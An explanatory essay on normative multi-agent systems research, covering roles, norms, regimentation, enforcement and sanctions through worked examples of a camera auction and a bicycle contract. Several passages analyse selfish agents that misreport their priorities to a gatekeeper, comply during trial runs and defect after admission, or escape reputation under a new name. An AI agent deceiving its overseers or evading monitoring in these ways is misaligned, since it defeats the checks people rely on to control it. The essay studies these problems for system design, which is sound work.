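# Roles, Expectations and Sanctions in Open Agent Societies

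## Open agent societies, and why cooperation cannot be assumed

An open agent society is a software system that programs from different developers can enter and leave. These programs are agents, which means that each chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, usually those of a person or firm it represents. Computer scientists call any system of interacting agents a multi-agent system. When a single team writes all the agents, it can build them to work together. The designer of an open society sets its rules but does not write the agents that enter it, and so cannot inspect their code or assume that they serve the society's purpose.

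In the early 2000s, Mehdi Dastani, Virginia Dignum, Frank Dignum and colleagues at Utrecht University proposed a remedy based on human organisations, in which an agent would enter a society by taking a role, much as a person takes a job. The role would determine what others may expect of the agent and what happens if it fails to meet those expectations. The proposal belongs to the study of normative multi-agent systems, in which norms regulate how agents treat one another. The difficult case is an agent that takes a role for its own reasons and does not care about the norms that come with it.

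### The basic terms, in a marketplace

*An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) illustrates its model with a trading society, much like an online marketplace. Suppose the agents buy and sell used cameras for their owners. The society exists to generate transactions. Sellers and buyers make the trades, a registrar keeps track of who is taking part, and a market master introduces sellers to buyers. A society in this sense has a purpose, a structure and a set of norms, unlike a crowd of programs that merely share a server.

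A *role* is a position described independently of who fills it. In the 2002 model it is a triple of goals, norms and interaction rules. The seller's goal is to sell goods, one of its norms might be to ship what a buyer has paid for, and its interaction rules define which dealings it may have with whom. Several agents can hold the same role, and one agent can hold several roles, within limits the designer sets. For example, a car seller is also a seller, a banker cannot be a seller at the same time, and a buyer may later become a preferred client.

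A *norm* states what the holder of a role must, may or must not do. Dignum and colleagues write the buyer's duty to pay as follows:

`OBL(buyer, pay-goods(Prod, Price, Seller), settle-trade)`

A norm can require whoever plays the buyer to pay the seller the price of the product at the "settle trade" stage. Because the norm names no particular agent, it also applies to programs written after it. According to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), a pattern in the behaviour of one individual alone in its environment is a habit, whereas a norm needs at least two parties. A norm also does not physically constrain anyone, since it exists only by the agreement of the society's members.

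A *violation* is a recorded state in which a norm has not been met. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2005), take over a compact definition from the logician John-Jules Meyer:

$O(a) \equiv [\neg a]V$

Action $a$ is obligatory exactly when not doing $a$ always leads to a state in which $V$, "there is a violation", is true. The formula classifies the omission of an obligatory action as a violation but does not prevent it.

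A *sanction* is a consequence attached to a violation, such as a fine, an added duty or loss of the role. Dignum and colleagues define it as a conditional obligation that removes the violation once the agent fulfils it, so a buyer who pays late and then pays the surcharge is back in good standing. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), instead treat deterrence as the main purpose and compensation for the injured party as a possible addition. They also separate direct sanctions, such as fines and bans, from indirect ones, such as a lower reputation score, which an agent may notice only when later trades fail. They see no useful electronic equivalent for some human punishments, such as prison.

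### Expectation as prediction and as demand

In this literature, "expectation" can mean a prediction or a demand, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a seller has shipped late on one order in ten. A buyer's agent with access to that record predicts that the next camera will arrive on time with a probability of about 90%. It also demands that the camera arrive on time, because the seller's role entitles buyers to that. If the camera is late, the buyer should lower its estimate a little. The seller did nothing wrong by being hard to predict, but it violated the demand and has to answer for that. The demand applies even when the buyer is nearly certain that a notorious seller will cheat.

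The Utrecht work relies on both senses of "expectation". Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe roles as specifying the society's expectations about an agent's activity, by which they mean demands. Dignum and colleagues write that commitments make coordination possible by showing agents what behaviour to expect from one another, which is closer to prediction. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (2013), likewise value norms because they reduce uncertainty and make the behaviour of others calculable.

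If agents are cooperative by design, meaning that their builders gave them the society's goals, then the role description predicts what they will do, apart from bugs. An agent from outside may not do what its role requires, so it needs a reason to comply.

### Why the agents are black boxes

Dignum and colleagues treat every agent that enters as a black box, partly because different developers write the agents independently of the society, in different languages and with different architectures. The society's designer therefore does not know their internals and cannot control them directly. Another reason is that an agent typically plays a role to advance its own objectives, and may not even represent the objectives of the society. Noriega and colleagues add that such agents may be malicious or incompetent, may work for principals with conflicting interests, and can leave when they like.

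The black-box assumption restricts what a norm can be about. A marketplace can require that the camera arrive by Friday, but it cannot usefully require that the seller sincerely intend to send it. The 2002 model includes this restriction in its logic through an operator $E_a$, read "agent $a$ sees to it that", which specifies an observable result but not how the agent brings it about. Some norms concern more than observable results. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give the example of a norm that reviewers should judge a paper on its quality and not on personal considerations. The organisation cannot observe a reviewer's grounds for a decision, so it has to substitute something it can check, such as a duty to give objective reasons. The substitute is weaker because a reviewer can give respectable reasons that played no part in the decision.

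Dignum and colleagues conclude that the designer can enforce the intended behaviour only through "norms, rules and sanctions". They argue that the designer controls neither how the agents are built nor what they do, so the running society may depart from its design, and any correction has to work from outside the agents. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues repeat the claim almost word for word in 2005.

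A norm, or a rule that merely restates it, influences an agent only if the agent is already disposed to comply. A sanction can also influence agents without that disposition, because it changes what they get for their actions. The designer has some control over entry too, since the model sets preconditions for each role and has the agent agree to a social contract on how it will play the role. But a promise from an unknown program is worth little unless breaking it brings a sanction. Dignum and colleagues do not claim that sanctions are enough. They cite the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argued that social control alone cannot secure order among autonomous agents and that a society must also cope with behaviour nobody intended.

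### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation secures compliance without influencing anybody's choice, by making violations impossible. Enforcement leaves violations possible, but detects and responds to them. Noriega and colleagues, who call enforcement "regulation", credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with introducing the distinction to this field. Grossi and colleagues trace regimentation to Jones and Sergot's 1993 paper on law and computer systems.

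Grossi and colleagues use chess to explain the difference between regimenting rules and enforcing them. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, because it makes breaking them impossible. On a physical board, a player can move a rook like a bishop, and a referee then enforces the rules by ordering the player to take the move back. Online shops also use regimentation when they prevent customers from getting goods delivered before consenting to the card payment.

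Regimentation gives certainty, and designers pay for it in several ways.

- It can make ordinary dealings slow. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverer waits while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. Nobody would ever accept a damaged delivery, and everybody would have to be at home.
- It is rigid. AMELI, a software platform for electronic institutions, pairs every agent with a "governor" program that lets only permitted actions through, so the designer has to know all the permissible moves beforehand. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, complained that most open-agent systems of the time constrained behaviour in this manner and severely limited the agents' autonomy.
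- It reaches only what the software controls. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The camera marketplace can hold back a buyer's money. It cannot make the seller put a camera in the box.
- It removes information. If no agent can cheat, then honest conduct tells the others nothing, and a reputation score has nothing to measure.

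Enforcement avoids these costs and brings its own. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), break it down into monitoring the agents, deliberating about what they did and applying sanctions. All of that takes machinery, and Grossi and colleagues point out that the machinery consists of more norms. One of their examples follows the Spanish organ transplant system. The original norm forbids the use of racial data in allocating organs. A check norm obliges an inspector to make random checks every two months. A reaction norm requires a fine for a hospital that used the data. But the inspector may fail to inspect, and then the check norm itself needs enforcing. They put the regress in a formula:

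$\mathrm{Implement}(S) = \mathrm{Enforce}(S \setminus \mathrm{Regiment}(S))$

Here $S$ is the set of norms to implement, $\mathrm{Regiment}(S)$ is the part that the designer makes unbreakable, and $\mathrm{Enforce}$ takes the rest and adds norms for checking and reacting. If the designer regiments everything, nothing remains to implement. Otherwise the result is another set of norms that someone has to implement in turn.

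Human institutions stop the regress after a few levels, for example at a supreme court whose mistakes nobody punishes. Grossi and colleagues think one level is enough in software, because the designer can program the enforcer (the agent or mechanism that detects violations or applies sanctions) and so regiment its duties. This is a sensible engineering answer, but the society then depends completely on the enforcer's cooperation instead of the traders' goodwill. Grossi and colleagues concede in a footnote that their answer would no longer hold if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers.

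In practice they expect a mixture, with a small number of regimented norms and enforcement for the others.

### Which societies presume cooperation

How much of this apparatus a society needs depends on its members. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues offer designers three templates: the market, the hierarchy and the network. They draw on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea that transaction costs determine the choice between market and hierarchy. Markets suit simple, low-risk exchanges, while uncertainty, specialised investment and the risk of opportunism favour hierarchy. The network comes from the sociologist Walter Powell.

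| | Market | Network | Hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of society | Open | Based on trust | Closed |
| What moves the agents | Self-interest | Mutual interest | Dependency |
| Coordination | Prices | Collaboration | Supervision |
| Roles that keep order | Matchmaker, reputation facilitator, market master | Matchmaker, gatekeeper, notary, monitor | Controller, interface agent |
| Settling conflicts | Haggling, or the courts | Reciprocity and reputation | Supervision |

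Cooperation can be assumed only in a hierarchy, where agents are "usually fully cooperative" and follow lines of command. Sanctions there have little use beyond catching malfunctions. In a market, every agent seeks the best bargain for itself. A network falls between the two. Its agents may be self-interested, but they agree to collaborate on a goal that benefits them all, and they cooperate as long as that agreement is worth keeping.

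Hierarchy is the better choice, by Williamson's reasoning, where opportunism is a serious risk. But this does not help an open society, because the hierarchy template deals with opportunists by keeping them out. The notary, who records agreements, and the monitor, who checks and enforces the rules, oddly appear in the network template and not in the market template, where self-interest is strongest. The market template relies on reputation and, if haggling fails, on courts. A designer who wants sanctions inside a marketplace of strangers therefore has to add monitoring.

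### From role to sanction

Put together, these pieces form a sequence by which a role might govern an agent that does not care about the society's norms:

1. The society assigns a role. The camera dealer's agent registers as a seller.
2. Expectations follow from the role. Buyers may now demand shipment within the agreed time.
3. Someone observes what the agent does, through its outward behaviour alone.
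4. The enforcer compares the behaviour with the norm and records a violation if the camera has not gone out.
5. The enforcer applies the sanction, say a fine or a suspension.
6. The agent takes the prospect of the sanction into account when it next chooses whether to ship.

The designer can build the first five steps, but the sixth happens inside the agent, which is a black box. Grossi and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee a sanction will have the right effect on every agent that might join. A ban hurts an agent that needs this marketplace but not one that can trade elsewhere. Probation works on people because they take it as a warning, which most programs would not do. A simple agent has no concept of a sanction and treats it like any other event in its environment, so the pressure falls on the developer to redesign the agent. A sophisticated agent understands the sanction, weighs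 it against the gain from breaking the norm, and breaks the norm whenever the gain is greater.

*Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, a later paper on the same problem, criticizes the 2005 Utrecht framework for not working out how to manage sanctions. It also faults other proposals for open systems for saying too little about why an agent ought to comply at all. The criticism is fair, because a fine completes step five but does not change the agent's next choice if the agent's goals give it no reason to avoid the fine.

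## Taking up a role: the Utrecht account of 2003 and 2004

When a shopping agent registers as a buyer in an online auction, the auction adds a line to its records, but it is less obvious what should change inside the agent. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003) set out to define that change in *Role-assignment in open agent societies*. They observed that agents in open systems take up roles only temporarily. A personal assistant that buys things on the Internet might be an auction buyer this afternoon and have nothing to do with the auction tomorrow. Its developer therefore cannot treat "buyer" as a fixed part of the agent, and needs a precise account of what it means for an agent to take up a role and to enact (play) it.

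Dastani and colleagues described this as ongoing research. They wanted to determine what it means to enact a role and under what conditions an agent can do so. They also defined possible relations between roles and agents, and discussed how an agent's architecture and functions must change when it enters an open system. Some later designs keep the role inside the organisation and leave the agent unchanged.

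Requiring changes in the agent is hard to reconcile with the black-box assumption, because the auction's designer can neither make the changes nor check for them. An account of enactment is therefore mainly advice to developers who want their agents to play roles properly. It also helps us think about agents that do not care about their roles, because it shows where a duty can be lost between the role description and the agent's behaviour.

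### How an agent turns duties and desires into goals

Some of the same researchers had already proposed an internal design for agents. BOID, which Broersen, Dastani and colleagues introduced in *The BOID Architecture*, has four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions (what the agent has already decided to do) and desires (what it would like). Dastani and van der Torre (2002) write in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* that obligations were added to the older belief-desire-intention model partly to represent social commitments.

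Each component is a set of conditional rules, written $a \hookrightarrow b$. In the obligation component, such a rule means that if the agent has derived $a$, and $b$ would not contradict anything derived so far, then $b$ ought to become a goal. The agent works out its goals like this:

1. It starts from its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It looks for applicable rules. The rule $a \hookrightarrow b$ is applicable if $a$ follows from what the agent has derived so far and neither $b$ nor $\neg b$ does.
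3. It applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds $b$ to the set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule is applicable.

A separate module then plans actions to reach the goals in the final set.

The priorities in step 3 settle every conflict by determining which rule is applied first. Once $b$ is in the set, no later rule can add $\neg b$, however important the duty or desire behind that rule.

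### Enact, activate, deactivate, deact

Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2004), in *Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming*, divided role-taking into four operations that an agent performs: enact, deact, activate and deactivate. They gave the operations a formal semantics, as a basis for agent programming languages such as 3APL. BOID has no notion of a role, but its components make it easy to see what each operation has to accomplish. Joining the two, as an illustration and not as the 2004 semantics, gives this sequence for a shopping agent that enters a camera auction:

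1. *Enact.* The agent accepts the buyer role and stores the role's description apart from its own material. It gains beliefs about how the auction works, for example that a winning bid is binding. The buyer's goal of acquiring goods and the rule that a winner must pay are now on file, but the agent does not reason with them yet. Its own goals stay as they were.
2. *Activate.* The agent starts to play the role. The buyer's goal now competes with the agent's own goals, and the duty to pay joins the obligation rules. The agent's beliefs need not change. This is the first point at which role and agent can conflict.
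3. *Deactivate.* The agent stops playing the role for the moment, perhaps to sell its owner's old camera as a seller. It sets the buyer's goal and rules aside without deleting them, and it keeps what it has learned, including the fact that it won a camera.
4. *Deact.* The agent gives up the role and deletes the buyer's goal and rules. It may keep its beliefs about prices and other bidders.

Separating enactment from activation lets an agent hold several roles and act in one of them at a time. A duty can therefore persist in the society after it has stopped influencing the agent. Suppose the agent wins the camera and deactivates the buyer role before paying. The duty to pay no longer affects which goals it chooses, but the seller is still entitled to the money and the deadline still applies. If the agent deacts the role, it no longer has any internal rule to pay. The auction can refuse to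 recognise a resignation while a payment is outstanding and can go on recording a violation, but it cannot stop a program from deleting its own rules.

### One role, two buyers

An agent can also fail to pay with the role fully active. Suppose the shopping agent wins the camera for €200. Its owner has told it to keep costs down, and it can keep costs down by not paying. Its rules are as follows, where $\top$ stands for a condition that always holds:

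| Component | Rule | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | pay $\hookrightarrow$ ¬save | If I pay, I do not keep costs down. |
| Belief | save $\hookrightarrow$ ¬pay | If I keep costs down, I do not pay. |
| Obligation | won $\hookrightarrow$ pay | A buyer who wins must pay. |
| Desire | $\top$ $\hookrightarrow$ save | Keep costs down. |

The agent starts from the observation that it won. Neither belief rule applies yet, because the agent has derived neither "pay" nor "save". If it processes obligations before desires, it adds "pay". The first belief rule then adds "¬save", which blocks the desire. The agent ends with {won, pay, ¬save} and sends the money.

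If the agent processes desires before obligations, it adds "save" and then, by the other belief rule, "¬pay". The obligation rule's condition still holds, but the agent can no longer apply the rule. The result is {won, save, ¬pay}, which the auction can record as a violation.

Both buyers enacted the same role, observed the same facts and hold identical rules, so inspecting their programs would not reveal a norm that the cheat lacks.

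Dastani and van der Torre call an agent *social* if its obligations overrule its desires. Here, an agent is *selfish* if its desires overrule its obligations. This follows their formula and their list of selfish types, although their prose says that a selfish agent's desires overrule its intentions. In their example, an agent going to a conference in Washington is obliged to take a cheap room, wants to stay near the conference site, and believes that no room is both cheap and near. The social agent takes a cheap room farther away, and the selfish agent takes an expensive one nearby.

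Four components can come in 24 strict orders. Dastani and van der Torre keep the six in which beliefs come first, since an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs is engaged in wishful thinking. Each order has a name made of the components' initials, so a BIDO agent processes beliefs, then intentions, then desires, then obligations. (One of the six orders is confusingly also called BOID.) Running the auction through all six, with and without an earlier intention, gives the following results:

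| Order | Type | No earlier intention | Already intends to pay | Already intends to keep the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOID | Social | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| BODI | Social | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| BIOD | Social | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| BIDO | Selfish | Keeps the money | Pays | Keeps the money |
| BDIO | Selfish | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| BDOI | Selfish | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

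So a social agent is not always reliable. BIOD puts duty before desire but existing plans before both, so it will not pay if it has already decided not to. Dastani and van der Torre argue that intentions deserve this much weight because they exist to make behaviour stable. They accept that someone who intends to go to the cinema but has a duty to visit his mother will go to the cinema unless he reconsiders. Conversely, a selfish BIDO agent pays if it decided to do so when it placed its bid. Only BOID and BODI pay in every column.

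Real agents could be harder to predict than the table suggests. If an agent gives obligations and desires equal priority, the procedure produces both final sets, one in which the agent pays and one in which it does not, and the priorities provide no basis for choosing between them. An agent can also rank individual rules, so that it honours its duty to pay but ignores a duty to leave honest feedback. Dastani and van der Torre allow for this by dividing the components further. Their classification describes the types of agent a developer could build, but provides no evidence of how many of each type would turn up at an auction.

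A fixed order is also a crude way to settle conflicts. Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, argue that a system may perform worse if each agent decides for itself whether to comply, but that rigidly enforcing every norm may also do harm, partly by obstructing agents' goals when it should not. They propose resolving conflicts between desires and norms by argumentation. That would suit agents whose developers want them to weigh norms sensibly, but an open society cannot assume that an outside agent will accept the outcome.

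Assigning an agent the buyer role therefore creates an expectation that it will pay, but does not guarantee payment. The seller may demand €200, but to predict that the money will arrive, it would have to know the order in which this particular buyer applies its rules and what the buyer already intends, and the role description includes neither. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) deals with allocating norms to agents while a system is running. It also notes that open systems may punish agents that do not comply, which would be unnecessary if allocating a norm ensured compliance.

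### Screening by a gatekeeper

If some buyers do not pay, the auction could try to admit only those that will. In *Agreeing on role adoption in open organisations*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2012) worked out how an organisation might screen applicants. They extended OperA, a framework for specifying open organisations, in which every organisation includes a *gatekeeper* that admits agents and assigns them roles. The gatekeeper is an institutional role, meaning the organisation's designer programs the agent that fills it. Buyer and seller are external roles, open to agents from outside.

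To screen anybody, the gatekeeper needs a list of what the role requires. Aldewereld and colleagues describe requirements as capabilities of four kinds: performing an action, perceiving something, communicating something and achieving a goal. An auction buyer might have to be able to place a bid, see the current price, confirm a payment and complete a purchase. Admission then goes as follows:

1. The agent asks to play a role.
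2. The gatekeeper asks about each capability that the role requires.
3. The agent states, for each one, whether it has it.
4. The gatekeeper assigns the role if the agent has claimed every capability, and otherwise rejects the application.

The designer can make this stricter or looser by changing the gatekeeper's own norms. A strict norm forbids the gatekeeper to admit an agent that lacks even one required capability. Aldewereld and colleagues think this may be impractical, and suggest that the gatekeeper might require a minimum number of capabilities or only the most important ones. The gatekeeper could also offer the applicant a different role, or negotiate terms for the original one, which then go into a social contract. The researchers leave for further research the possibility that a team could fill one role by combining its members' abilities.

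The test case was a simulation called Blocks World for Teams, in which robots search rooms for coloured blocks and carry them to a drop zone in a set order. Searchers find the blocks, and deliverers fetch them. A searcher has to perceive colours, so the gatekeeper would turn away a colour-blind applicant for that role and might suggest that it become a deliverer instead. Screening makes sense here because a fine would not enable a colour-blind robot to see colours, and the team is better off learning of the limitation before it relies on the robot's reports.

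But the robots in the simulation work as a team on a shared task, and the main risk is that one of them cannot do its part. In an auction, a bidder may be able to pay but prefer not to.

Aldewereld and colleagues treat a capability as necessary for the corresponding behaviour but not sufficient. Their formal definition even turns each capability into a norm:

$\mathrm{cap}_r(\mathrm{ableToDo}, \alpha) \equiv O_r(\mathrm{ableToDo}(\alpha))$

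The role $r$ requires the capability to do $\alpha$ exactly when whoever plays $r$ has an obligation to be able to do $\alpha$. The obligation lasts as long as the agent plays the role. An agent that loses the capability, or never had it, therefore violates the obligation, and the organisation still has to detect the violation and decide how to respond.

### Why screening cannot replace sanctions

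The selfish buyer can get through the basic protocol without lying. The gatekeeper asks what the agent is able to do, and the selfish buyer can place bids and transfer money. The two buyers in the auction differ only in whether they put duty or desire first.

The gatekeeper could instead ask the agent, "When your duties conflict with your desires, which do you follow?" But the agent uses those same priorities to decide how to answer. A social agent with a duty to answer honestly does so. A selfish agent with the same duty and a desire to get into the auction puts the desire first and claims to be social. An auction that relied on the answer would turn away applicants who honestly reported unwelcome priorities and admit those who lied about them.

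Aldewereld and colleagues ask whether a gatekeeper can trust any agent that claims the right capabilities, and they list several ways to check. Each would help with an incompetent agent. They work less well on one that is competent and misreports itself:

- A trusted third party could certify the agent. This is easy for the gatekeeper, but somebody else must now examine the agent, and the certificate covers the program that the certifier examined. The developer may change the program afterwards.
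- The gatekeeper could hold a trial run. A selfish agent that wants to enter has every reason to pay during the trial, because paying is how it gets what it wants. The conflict between its duty and its desire appears only after admission, when it owes €200.
- The gatekeeper could consult the agent's reputation. That requires a history, which a new agent does not have and which an old agent may escape by returning under another name.
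- The gatekeeper could ask for the agent's essential code and verify it formally. Aldewereld and colleagues call this "probably least attractive" because it is so much more complex. It also gives up the black-box assumption, and the agent could hand over code other than the code it runs.

They also suggest that the gatekeeper monitor agents while they play their roles and use the results when an agent applies for the same role again. This is their most useful proposal for an auction, because an agent's behavior when it owed money is better evidence than its earlier claims. But a gatekeeper that refuses to readmit a buyer because it didn't pay is applying a sanction.

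Sanctions have a further advantage over screening, which is that they can work on a selfish agent without anyone identifying it as selfish. Suppose the auction collects a €250 fine, in place of the price, from any winner who fails to pay. Paying €200 is now the cheaper course. If the agent knows this, it drops both of its old belief rules and adopts a new one:

`save ↪ pay`

The selfish buyer still processes its desire first and adds "save". This time its beliefs lead from "save" to "pay", so it ends with {won, save, pay}. Its priorities are unchanged, and it pays the seller to keep its owner's costs down, without using the obligation rule.

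This depends on what the agent believes. If its developer never gave it a way to learn about the fine, or if it expects to leave before anyone collects the fine, it keeps both the old belief rules and the €200.

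## A bicycle sale: sanctions written into a contract

The threat of a fine influences a selfish buyer only if the buyer expects to pay it, so a society also has to decide what happens when a buyer ignores the fine. In a 2002 example by Dignum and colleagues, two agents agree on the sale of a bicycle for €500 and write into a contract what follows if either fails to do its part. The example illustrates their contract notation, but it is also complete enough to test as a design.

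### Three models of one society

The sale takes place in the trading society of buyers, sellers, a registrar and a market master. Registrar and market master are institutional roles, which usually go to agents the members trust. Buyer and seller are external roles.

Dignum and colleagues describe such a society in three models, each of which contains the one before:

- The organisational model is what the designer writes before any agent arrives. It is a tuple $OM = (R, CF, I, N)$, made up of the roles, a shared framework for communication, the scenes in which agents interact, and the society's norms.
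- The social model, $SM = (OM, A, M)$, adds a set of actual agents $A$ and the contracts $M$ under which they play their roles.
- The interaction model, $IM = (SM, IC)$, adds the contracts $IC$ that the agents make with one another.

Agents in the trading society go through scenes for registering, announcing goods and negotiating, and end with "settle trade", where they exchange the bicycle and the money. The designer gives each scene a script containing *landmarks*, which are conditions that must hold however the agents play the scene. More landmarks leave the agents fewer decisions. The script for "settle trade" requires the buyer to pay but doesn't specify who goes first, how long each party has or what happens if one is late, so the agents set these terms in a contract.

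Dignum and colleagues compare the *social contract* between an agent and the society to a labour contract between an employee and a company. The social contract names the agent's role, the rules that apply, the period, the conditions on which the agent acts, and the sanctions. An *interaction contract* has much the same contents but is between agents. An agent that joins as a buyer and then buys three bicycles could have one social contract and three interaction contracts. If it fails to pay for one bicycle, it breaches the interaction contract with that seller, but its social contract determines whether it may stay in the marketplace.

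Virginia Dignum developed the framework further in her doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), and it became known as OperA. Its separation of models still appeals to designers who cannot see inside the agents. For example, *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022) adopts OperA mainly because it can describe how agents interact without knowing their internal architecture.

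### Obligations and violations in the contract logic

Both kinds of contract use the same language, which is based on the Logic for Contract Representation (LCR). LCR represents the future as a tree. Each node is a state of the society, each branch is an event, and each path is one way that things could go. Just after the bicycle arrives, for example, one branch leads to a state in which the buyer has paid and another to a state in which it has not.

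To describe both branches, the logic uses two expressions:

- $O_a\varphi$ means that agent $a$ has an obligation to see to it that $\varphi$ holds. States in which $\varphi$ holds are preferable, in that society, to states in which it does not.
- $\mathrm{viol}(a,\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ is in violation concerning $\varphi$.

A sanction needs no third expression, because it is itself a conditional obligation. For a buyer $B$ who pays late, it comes to this:

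$$\mathrm{viol}(B, \mathrm{paid}_{500}) \rightarrow O_B\,\mathrm{paid}_{510}$$

If the buyer is in violation over the €500, it must pay €510, and paying clears the violation.

Calling one world "preferable" to another makes sense for an open society only if the ranking is the society's and not the agent's. Dignum and colleagues write at one point that the agent concerned prefers worlds without the violation, which would be true of a cooperative buyer. But a selfish buyer may most prefer the world in which it has both the bicycle and the €500, even though that world contains a violation.

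Deadlines are harder to formalise than they look. In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues write $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ for agent $a$'s obligation to achieve $\rho$ before the deadline condition $\delta$ becomes true. Under their simpler definition, this obligation holds when, on every path, if $\delta$ arrives and $a$ has not yet seen to $\rho$, then $a$ is in violation at that moment. This has an odd consequence. Suppose that the buyer will repaint the bicycle before Friday on every path. Friday then never arrives before the repainting is done, so the definition is trivially satisfied, and the buyer has an obligation to repaint its own bicycle.

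They had already tried to rule out such outcomes in LCR, but they concede that the attempt left two gaps. An agent could be in violation before the deadline arrived, and could still be in violation after achieving the required result. In the sale, a buyer who paid on time could count as a defaulter. Their more complex definition closes both gaps by requiring a violation if, and only if, the agent has missed the deadline.

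But the same definition makes violations permanent, so a buyer who paid the €510 would remain in violation forever. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual practice, in which sanctions redeem violations. They suggest dropping the permanence and adding an axiom that triggers a sanction whenever a violation occurs. The bicycle contract needs a change like this because paying its late-payment penalty is supposed to redeem the violation.

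### Four ways the sale can end

The contract has four clauses:

1. Once the parties agree on the exchange, the seller must get the bicycle to the buyer within 2 days.
2. Once the buyer has the bicycle, it must pay the seller €500 within 1 day.
3. If the seller misses its deadline, the exchange is off.
4. If the buyer misses its deadline, it must pay €510 instead.

Dignum and colleagues draw the possible courses of events as a graph whose arrows represent what the parties do or fail to do. To compare the outcomes, suppose the buyer starts with €510 and the seller with the bicycle.

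| What happens | Seller ends with | Buyer ends with | State of the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller delivers, buyer pays on time | €500 | Bicycle and €10 | Both parties have complied |
| Seller delivers, buyer pays late with the surcharge | €510 | Bicycle | Buyer has redeemed its violation |
| Seller delivers, buyer never pays | Nothing | Bicycle and €510 | No clause applies |
| Seller does not deliver | Bicycle | €510 | The sale is off |

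The late buyer pays the seller €10 more than the punctual one, as compensation for waiting. Whether €10 deters lateness depends on what the buyer gains from keeping the €500 a little longer.

The two parties' deadlines also work differently. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues distinguish duties that end when the deadline passes from duties that continue after it. The duty to submit a conference paper ends at the deadline, because a late paper benefits nobody, but a driver who misses the date for paying a traffic fine still owes the fine. In the bicycle sale, clause 3 ends the seller's duty to deliver once the deadline passes, while the buyer must still pay after missing the deadline and owes an extra €10.

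### The seller's free exit

Clause 3 is too weak to hold the seller to the agreement if a better offer arrives. If a second buyer offers €550 for the bicycle the day after the agreement, the seller can let its two days run out, lose the €500 sale and take the better offer. The first buyer still has its money but has waited two days and may have passed up another bicycle.

Strictly speaking, the contract contains no sanction for the seller, because clause 3 only releases both parties and places no obligation on the seller. A seller with a better offer would want that release.

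Under the *General Terms and Conditions* of buycycle, a real online market for used bicycles, either side can withdraw free of charge before the sale is binding. A seller who cancels after the buyer has confirmed owes a $75 processing fee, and the sale officially ends only when buycycle receives it. The 2002 contract could easily include a similar clause as an obligation on the seller. If the fee were €75 and the seller in the example expected to have to pay it, the seller would keep to the original sale unless somebody offered more than €575.

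The contract also assumes that any failure is the fault of the agent who had the duty, although delivery and payment each take two agents. Suppose the buyer sends €500 on time and the seller refuses the transfer. The seller does not have the money at the deadline, so clause 4 appears to require the buyer to pay €510, and the seller gains €10 by refusing the payment. LCR's "sees to it that" operator makes this worse, since it records only whether the buyer brought about the result. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) develops a logic for two-party contracts that addresses this kind of problem. It models cooperation as a combination of the two agents' individual actions, identifies the exact moment of a breach, and analyses which agent is to blame. A contract between strangers would need a similar analysis before imposing a surcharge.

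### The buyer who refuses to pay €510

The surcharge in clause 4 is meant to make late payment unattractive. To see whether it gives a selfish buyer a reason to pay at all, it helps to work backwards from the end of the sale, assuming for the moment that the contract is all there is:

1. The buyer has the bicycle and owes €510. Paying costs €510, and refusing costs nothing, because no clause covers a refusal. The buyer refuses.
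2. One step earlier, the buyer has the bicycle and owes €500. It knows that it will never pay the €510, so the surcharge does not add to the cost of missing the deadline. The buyer refuses here too.
3. At the start, the seller still has the bicycle. If it foresees steps 1 and 2, it does not deliver, and clause 3 lets it off.

The sale is cancelled, although both agents would have preferred to complete it. The sanction fails because it is itself an obligation. It can influence a buyer who is careless about dates but eventually pays its debts. However, a buyer who disregards obligations can disregard this one too, even if the surcharge is raised to €1,000. Dignum and colleagues remark that a sale on these terms is typically possible when the two parties trust each other, but agents in an open society cannot take that trust for granted.

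Their graph marks the state after a refusal to pay €510 as unspecified by the contract, and they expect such states to be common because contracts need not cover everything. Society norms can then apply, and the buyer may, for instance, be expelled. The dispute then concerns the buyer's place in the society rather than the interaction contract.

Expulsion differs from the surcharge in who has to act. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, distinguishes the two kinds of sanction. An *a-sanction*, or active sanction, is something the violator must do, such as paying a fine. A *p-sanction*, or passive sanction, is something others may do to the violator, such as lowering its reputation or, as a final step, expelling it. If the violator performs its a-sanction in time, its broken commitment becomes "extinguished". Otherwise, the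 commitment becomes "irrecoverable", whether or not anyone applies the p-sanction.

A buyer that pays €510 extinguishes its violation. If it refuses, the violation becomes irrecoverable, and expelling the buyer does not require its cooperation. To make the threat of such sanctions dependable, Fornara and Colombetti propose that the software running the society carry them out, acting as a special agent that cannot make its own decisions. LCR contracts can name third parties to monitor the deal and apply sanctions, but the bicycle contract names only the buyer and the seller, so it has no such enforcer.

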